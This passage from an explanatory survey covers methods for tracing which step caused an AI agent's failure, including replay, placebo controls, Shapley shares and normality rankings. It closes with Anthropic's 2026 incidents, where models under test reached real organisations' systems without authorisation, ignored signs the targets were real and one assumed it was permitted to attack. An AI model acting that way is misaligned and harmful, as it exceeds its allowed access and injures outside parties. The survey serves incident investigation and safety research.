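Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, used replay to label runs automatically. A language model given the right answer proposed a small correction to the first step, and the agents continued from there. If they still failed, the model moved to the next step, stopping at the first correction that was followed by success. The researchers also inserted faults into successful runs and labelled the altered step as decisive if the run then failed. They collected more than 2,000 labelled runs this way and trained a small model on them.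 The trained model found the labelled step in 20.7 percent of the hand-built team's runs in Who&When, and in 37.3 to 42.9 percent of the other runs.

Luck can distort both kinds of label. If every rerun had a 20 percent chance of success whatever the correction, the search would stop before step 6 in 67 percent of runs, even if nothing before step 6 mattered. When a fault is inserted into a successful run, the rerun may fail for reasons unrelated to the fault. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, repeated 54 successful runs three times each without inserting any faults, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

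Luan and colleagues also studied 536 failed runs of web tasks. Rerunning them from the start without any guidance fixed 6.9 percent within three attempts, and asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer fixed 4.3 percent. The researchers then restored each run to a step that showed symptoms of trouble and gave the agent an instruction based on those symptoms. This fixed 20.2 percent in a single attempt, compared with 3.7 percent for restarting from a random step without such an instruction. The difference suggests that the diagnosis helped, but it is unclear whether the choice of step or the instruction mattered more.

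A rerun may produce the right answer without fixing the original fault. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they couldn't extract the weather records. In an unguided rerun they answered 30 percent, which was correct, but they still hadn't obtained the records and admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

### Counting any success as proof

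*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a responsibility score of 1 or 0. A language model proposes three replacements for the step, and the score is 1 if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. If several do, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

Taking the best of three attempts makes lucky results more likely. If each rerun succeeds by chance 20 percent of the time, at least one of three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. In a failed run with 20 irrelevant steps, about ten would then score 1. The problem is worse in the database example. Suppose the agent starts with a greeting that has no effect. If we replace the greeting three times and let the agent continue, the records survive at least once with probability 1 − 0.243³ = 0.99.

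Bonagiri and colleagues partly guard against this. Two more language models review each finding, although a step that scored 1 can pass if only one of them agrees with moderate confidence. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1, which suggests that the method was not accepting steps indiscriminately. On programming tasks, the researchers also ran the repaired code, so the result did not depend on a new random draw.

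On the other three kinds of task, however, they used a model to predict whether the changed run would succeed. They report repairing 555 of the 1,299 failures they studied (42.7 percent), but they counted 354 of those repairs on the basis of such predictions. A model that wrongly predicts success 20 percent of the time would create the same risk as a rerun that succeeds by luck. A safer score would compare the proportion of replacements that succeed with the success rate when the step stays the same.

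### Redrawing a step

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent decide again at the chosen step, with the same policy and information, rather than proposing a better action. The agent then continues to the end. Shah repeats this many times to estimate the probability of failure from that point, and compares it with the failure that occurred.

In the recorded database run, the agent greets the user, skips the backup, runs the broad command, loses the records and writes a closing message. Redrawing from each step gives these results:

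| Redraw from | Probability of loss | Fall from the recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.243 | 0.757 |
| Skipped backup | 0.243 | 0.757 |
| Broad command | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Closing message | 1 | 0 |

The greeting seems to matter as much as the skipped backup because redrawing it also redraws everything that follows. Shah deals with this problem by choosing the *latest* step whose effect is clearly above zero. After that point, redrawing a step no longer rescues the run. In the database run, that step is the broad command.

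The rule suits Shah's example of a customer-support agent that reads a malicious message, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. The agent has already decided by the time it issues the refund, so the rule picks the decision.

The rule is less reliable when the agent's environment is also random. Suppose the broad command were the only one available. Redrawing that step would always produce the same command, but the table would survive half the time, so the rule would still pick a step where the agent had no choice. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using mock tools that return reproducible results.

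### Sharing a failure among several steps

Testing one step at a time is also misleading when two steps cause a failure only together. Correcting either step makes the run succeed, so each appears fully responsible. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values over groups of steps, where the steps in a group are kept as they were and the rest are redrawn.

In a test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, their shares came out at 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step got about 0. We can check this by supposing that each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. The chance of failure is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with neither step fixed, 0.3 with one fixed as it was in the failed run, and 1 with both. Each step's share is therefore:

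½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. They measure a rise in probability, unlike the degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern calculate by counting changes.

For the database run, the chance of loss is 0.243 with nothing fixed, 0.38 with the skip fixed, 0.32 with the broad command fixed, and 0.5 with both. The shares are:

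- Greeting: 0
- Skipped backup: ½ × (0.38 − 0.243) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.32) = 0.158
- Broad command: ½ × (0.32 − 0.243) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.38) = 0.098

The greeting correctly gets a Shapley value of zero. The command's share is small because the agent picks the broad command 70 percent of the time, so redrawing that choice usually doesn't change it. Together, the two decisions account for the rise from 0.243 to 0.5, and the unlucky hit accounts for the remaining rise to 1.

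The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of orders. Each combination still needs many reruns, so Shah recommends calculating the shares only on demand.

### Subtracting a placebo

Canale and Soulis measure luck directly. For each suggested repair, they also replay the agent's *original* action from the same step, which serves as a placebo. The score is:

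success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The tests use a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock levels. The simulation is deterministic, so the same actions always give the same results, and only the agent's choices vary between replays. Before each test, a program repeats every earlier action and checks that every response matches the recording exactly. Another program decides whether the task succeeded by comparing the final records with the correct ones, so no person or language model has to judge the result.

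In what Canale and Soulis call the autopsy, a language model reads the whole run and is told that the run failed, but not why. It must choose one step and one replacement action for that step, and it can't send the agent any advice. The original agent then continues the run five times from the replacement and five times from the action it first took.

Canale and Soulis selected failures that were not mainly due to bad luck. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and at least four of five replays from the first action it could not undo, such as sending a refund. This left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps. The recorded database run would probably not qualify, because replaying its broad command saves the records half the time.

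A placebo was still needed even with the selection. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time, which is higher than the 20 percent in the calculation of lucky flips above. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those successes.

The 13 models tested scored between 32.3 and 51.3 percentage points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Every model got the same five failures wrong, perhaps because these involved several independent mistakes that one action couldn't fix.

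Making GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step cut its score from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with other models was also a poor predictor of success. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87 percent of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

In one run, an agent issued several refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an inadequate email. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, which led to success in four or five of five replays, compared with one in five for the placebo. Three others made the agent check an order at step 34. Two of these repairs led to success in three of five replays, compared with none for the placebo. A benchmark with a single correct label would mark one of these steps wrong, though repairs at both worked.

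Five replays give little information about a single failure. If the true success rate were 50 percent both with the replacement and with the placebo, the score would often differ from zero by 30 points or more by chance. Averaging over 62 failures reduces this error, but an engineer investigating one run would need many more replays.

### Four rankings of the same run

A placebo gives more sensible scores for the database run. Replacing the greeting with another greeting changes nothing, so the greeting scores 0. The probability of survival is 0.962 if the agent takes the backup and 0.62 if it skips it again, so the backup step scores 0.342. Without a backup, the probability of survival is 0.9 with the narrow command and 0.5 with the broad one, so the command step scores 0.4.

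The ranking can change in hindsight, when this run's luck is held fixed. The backup then has a 0.9 chance of saving the records, and the narrow command has a 0.8 chance under the nested noise model.

| Method | Greeting | Skipped backup | Broad command | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing, compared with the recorded loss | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.62 | Greeting and backup tie |
| Shapley shares | 0 | 0.158 | 0.098 | Backup |
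| Best replacement, minus placebo | 0 | 0.342 | 0.40 | Command |
| Hindsight, nested noise | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Backup |

The last two rows differ because a backup helps only if the agent hits the table, and in some replays it never does. After skipping the backup, the agent hits the table in 38 percent of replays, and a backup would save the records in 90 percent of those, so the backup scores 0.38 × 0.9 = 0.342. Replays from the broad command hit the table 50 percent of the time, so the narrow command scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The backup loses more credit because it comes earlier, when more can still go right by chance.

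If the replay also forced the agent to run the broad command again, the backup would score 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and rank first. So an investigator who wants to know what would have saved this run can't rely on choosing the repair with the highest replay score. Reliably telling 0.342 from 0.40 would also take several hundred replays of each version.

The earliest, latest and largest effects can occur at three different steps. Suppose the system also has an undo button that recovers a deleted table 20 percent of the time, and the agent always ends the session without trying it. The earliest mistake is still the skipped backup, and the broad command still has the largest score against a placebo, 0.40. The latest step where another action would have helped is now ending the session, because pressing the button would have scored 0.2. Shah's version of the latest-step rule would still pick the broad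 command, because an agent that never presses the button won't press it when it decides again.

### What a successful repair leaves open

A repair can work even if it is not made at the step where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run, but only the first addresses why the agent got the amount wrong. They accept this, and say that a study of why agents fail would need labels as well as replay.

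Repairing a step can make a failure less likely even if the step did not cause it. Suppose we replace the database agent's greeting with a command that takes a backup. The records then survive with probability 0.962, compared with 0.757 for the placebo, so the replacement scores 0.205. Few people would say that the greeting caused the loss. The score measures how much a different action at that step could have helped, which depends on the replacement the investigator chooses.

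Replay can also miss a cause that stopped a backup cause from acting. In the purge variant, replacing the command with an action that leaves the disk alone scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, even though the command destroyed the records. To show that the command was a cause, the replay would also have to keep the purge from running, which a single replacement action can't do.

An ordinary replay also does not reproduce the luck of the original run. Luan and colleagues restored the steps before each fault exactly, but the same failure recurred in only 80.8 percent of replays. Shah found that a language model on a local machine could repeat its answers exactly with a fixed random seed, but hosted models may vary even on their most predictable setting. Using the same random numbers for the original and changed runs would bring replay closer to a hindsight test. Shah leaves this for later work because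 it is hard to do once the two runs contain different text. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same luck in two different situations, which is the same problem as choosing between noise models.

Real tools also make replays difficult in practice. During one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. Other tools have side effects each time an agent uses them, so a replay could send a second refund or delete another database. Shah excludes such tools, and Canale and Soulis avoid the side effects by working in a simulation. A company investigating a loss like PocketOS's would first need an isolated copy of its systems as they were before the deletion, which may be impossible to make if the agent destroyed the only copy of the data.

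## Choosing which causes to report

Under several of these accounts, a loss has more causes than an incident report can list, so the report's author has to choose. Degrees of responsibility rank causes by how much else would have had to change, and replay scores rank them by how much a repair would have helped. But people also choose causes according to what they expected to happen.

### Departures from what is normal

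In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock add these expectations to the Halpern-Pearl definition. They use "normal" for both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen, and they rank possible worlds by how normal they are. A world here is a complete set of values for the variables in the model. To show that an event was a cause, an investigator needs a *witness*, a world where something else replaces the event and the outcome doesn't occur. The ranking then does two jobs:

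- An event counts as a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as what actually happened.
- The best cause is the one with the most normal witness.

Suppose someone lights a match and starts a fire. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no lit match, which is ordinary. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is much stranger than what happened, so we don't report the oxygen as a cause.

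Halpern and Hitchcock draw support from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. A receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist then has no pen when she needs one. The problem depends equally on both actions. But on a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused it and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did.

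Other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller difference, with average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that professors were allowed to take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing in both stories, so people seem to judge causes partly by comparing them with one another.

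The ranking depends on whose standard of "normal" the investigator uses. Suppose a backup would have saved the records in the recorded database run. This agent usually skips the backup and usually picks the broad command. If its habits set the standard, it is hard to rank a world with a backup or a narrow command as at least as normal as the actual one. A broad command misses as often as it hits, so a world with a miss is as normal as the actual one, and only the hit remains as a cause. If the company's rules set the standard and require a backup, a world with a backup is more normal than the actual one, and the skipped backup ranks above the hit.

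An agent could therefore stop its mistakes from counting as causes by making them often enough. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar worry about a neighbour who promises to water someone's flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would see the neighbour as less of a cause of the flowers' death, though no less at fault. For an incident report, the company's rules seem a better standard than the agent's habits.

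Some readers will object that causation should not depend on anyone's rules. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations of a causal model are objective, but that we should not expect actual causation to be, because people use it to assign responsibility after the fact. They also cite a suggestion that such judgments help people find the right thing to correct. These are reasonable grounds for using the ranking to choose what to report, but they are less convincing as a defence of the first rule, under which an event that made a difference may not count as a cause at all.

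The ranking can also be chosen to support almost any verdict. With the same equation for the flowers, different rankings can make omissions always causes, never causes, lesser causes, or causes only when someone had a duty to act. Halpern and Hitchcock intend this, since they want to represent disagreements rather than settle them.

Writing down a full ranking is impractical for all but the smallest models. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, calculate that five yes-or-no variables give 32 worlds, which can be ranked in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways even without ties. They propose deriving most of the ranking from the model's equations, treating worlds that obey them as more normal, and then listing the exceptions.

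### Things that could have been in the way

Standard definitions count some events as causes only because they could have interfered. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that pushes a block along a line from position 50 to position 52, while an obstacle sits well behind the robot at position 20. The obstacle's position counts as a cause of the block's final position because an obstacle directly in front of the block would have stopped it. The position of every other object in the room counts as a cause for the same reason, however far away the object is.

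A ranking of worlds could exclude such objects, but nobody can write one by hand for a complex environment with continuous positions. Chuck and colleagues instead divide the possible states into sets, called *invariant preimages*, according to which variables affect the outcome there. In most states, only the robot's position affects where the block ends up, but in a small group of states, with the obstacle just ahead, the obstacle's position matters too. As in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, a *functional actual cause* must make a difference to the outcome with selected variables held at their actual values, and must contain nothing unnecessary. Chuck and colleagues add that the actual state must belong to a set where only the cause's own variables affect the outcome.

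The obstacle is not a cause because the actual state belongs to the set where only the robot matters. Moving the obstacle in front of the block would change the outcome, but the resulting state would be outside that set.

To avoid an arbitrary division into sets, the method multiplies the size of each set by the number of variables that matter in it, adds up the results, and chooses the division with the smallest total. Chuck and colleagues also built an algorithm, JACI, that learns the sets from recorded data. Their definition gave the accepted answers on a collection of standard examples. In simulations of random vectors, a small version of the game Breakout, and a robot pushing objects in two dimensions, JACI identified causes significantly more accurately than rules of thumb such as how close two objects are.

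They compare the distant obstacle to the Queen of England, who could have watered your flowers but didn't. The comparison is not entirely convincing. If one watering by anybody would have saved the flowers, the equation treats the Queen and the gardener alike. People expect the gardener, not the Queen, to water them, but that expectation has to come from outside the equation.

The method is therefore best at removing factors that didn't matter. It gives an investigator little help with the recorded database run, because the missing backup and the hit both mattered in the state that actually occurred.

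### Explaining the agent's decision

A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know why it changed lanes, not what caused a crash. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, present a system called CEMA for answering such questions. It needs a simulator that can generate possible futures, but no causal graph. It works as follows:

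1. Go back to a point before the action in question.
2. Simulate 100 possible futures from there, and record whether the car takes the action in each one and how well it does on measures such as journey time and collisions.
3. To find the car's reasons, compare its average results in futures with the action and futures without it.
4. To find the outside causes, describe the other vehicles by simple features, such as "slows down" or "is slower than us". Then fit a statistical model that predicts the action from these features, and rank them by their weight in the model.

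In one test, another vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down, and the car changed lanes. CEMA's top reason was a shorter journey, and its outside causes included the other vehicle's slowing down. Its answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four driving scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tried. When they raised the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which gave 180 features, CEMA still picked out the same main causes.

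To see what people thought of these explanations, the researchers first asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. They then had 200 others rate CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers didn't mark which explanations came from CEMA, the gap was 0.22 points and significant. People asked about trust after reading explanations scored 0.11 points higher than those asked beforehand. These results show that people liked the explanations, which doesn't mean the explanations were correct.

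CEMA tests something weaker than actual causation, because a feature can correlate with an action without causing it. Its features include what other vehicles do after the car starts to act. If simulated drivers react to the car, CEMA could list another vehicle's braking as a cause of the car cutting in, even though the vehicle braked because the car cut in.

In the database example, if we simulate futures from the start, a loss has a simple correlation of 0.72 with a hit, 0.39 with skipping the backup and 0.27 with the broad command. These correlations would be the same for a run in which the agent took a backup and the restore failed, although skipping the backup can't have caused that loss.

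Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, do test actual causation, but the outcome they explain is the agent's choice of action. They write the calculation that produces the agent's policy as a causal model and apply the Halpern-Pearl definition to it. Their method searches for the values that caused the choice by working back from it through the calculation, one layer at a time. It then discards any set of causes that contains a smaller set of causes. The results are exact, apart from the rounding of continuous values, when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead. For larger problems, they use approximations, such as limiting how many other values may change at once.

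The same framework can provide several kinds of explanation. Suppose a planning agent has no backup and chooses its command by expected score. It gets 100 points for the space that the broad command frees, 40 for the narrow one, and −100 for losing the records. The broad command is worth 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the narrow one 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 30, so the agent runs the broad command. We can then ask about different parts of the calculation:

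- *Rewards*: with a penalty of 200, the commands would be worth 0 and 20, and the agent would have chosen the narrow one. The low penalty is a cause of its choice.
- *Transition probabilities*: if the agent had put the broad command's chance of a hit at 0.8, that command would have been worth 20, less than the narrow one. Its estimate of 0.5 is also a cause.
- *State*: with a backup, the commands would be worth 95 and 39, so the agent would still have chosen the broad one. The missing backup is not a cause of the choice.

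If the command then damages the table, the missing backup can still be a cause of the *loss*. Investigators should therefore look at the penalty if they want to change the agent's behaviour, and at the backup if they want to protect the records.

Nashed and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the first, participants significantly preferred these explanations to ones from existing methods based on rules of thumb. In the second, set in a self-driving car, the researchers looked at whether people's preferences depend on how much control they have over the vehicle.

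### How people assign causes to AI systems

Courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a harm, so ordinary judgments about AI may affect who has to pay. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested these judgments in five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. The researchers then varied who chose the goal, who chose the method and who did the hacking:

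| Story | Person's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| User tells AI to hack | 82 | 62 |
| AI asks a person for money; person decides to hack | 93 | 27 |
| AI tells a person to hack | 84 | 56 |

When the first party only asked for money, participants gave the higher rating to whoever decided to hack. Ranking by normality produces the same order, because asking for money is ordinary and hacking a bank is not. When one party told the other to hack, participants rated the human higher, whether the human gave the instruction or followed it.

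None of the formal accounts fully explains this second pattern. When the user told the AI to hack, participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), so a but-for test would not distinguish the two. A process account might pick the AI as the cause, since it carried out the hacking. Both broke the law, so normality doesn't distinguish them either, unless we consider it normal for an AI to do as it is told. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to refuse.

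In another study, the researchers added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI when the AI had decided to hack, and about as causal as the user when the user had ordered it. Adding the developer lowered ratings of the user but barely affected ratings of the AI.

The rating of a user who had only asked for money also fell, from 51 to 25, when the story divided the same AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Shapley values can fall in the same way, because if a failure needs every part, two parts get a half each and three get a third. But participants rated each party separately and could have given all of them 100. An incident report that lists more components of an AI system may therefore make the system's user look less responsible for the same action.

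All five studies used versions of one story, which told participants either that the AI had "decided, autonomously" or that it had followed instructions. In a real incident, people may disagree about which of these happened.

### One incident, three reports

This problem arose in practice in 2026. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment in September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the misconfiguration was in a third party's test environment.

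At least three things contributed to the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. It also found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete their task. The models also ran without the safeguards that come with released versions, as is standard in such tests. Later checks showed that one released model's safeguards would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

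An engineer, a model developer and an injured party could each put a different one of these first:

| Who is reporting | Main cause | What should have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer responsible for the test environment | The misconfiguration | The environment was cut off from the internet |
| Model developer | The models' handling of the evidence and their recklessness | The models stopped when their targets might be real |
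| Injured party | The decision to test without safeguards before confirming isolation | The test could not affect outsiders |

The three reports are compatible because nobody claims to have found the sole cause or denies that another event made a difference. They differ because each person has a different standard for what should have happened and a different idea of what to put right. The engineer can fix the connection today. The developer has to plan for the next time isolation fails, and Anthropic holds that its models should behave well even then. The injured party had no control over the test and wants to know who should answer for it.

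Anthropic's two accounts are harder to reconcile. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. The accounts differ over what the models would have done if they had taken the evidence seriously, and choosing a standard can't settle that.

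To find out, Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, one model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting how that model read the evidence might not have been enough without also making it less reckless. A second model had stopped in the original run when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. A third had known its target was real and assumed it was allowed to attack. Adding signs that nobody had authorised the attack made that model much less likely to go ahead.
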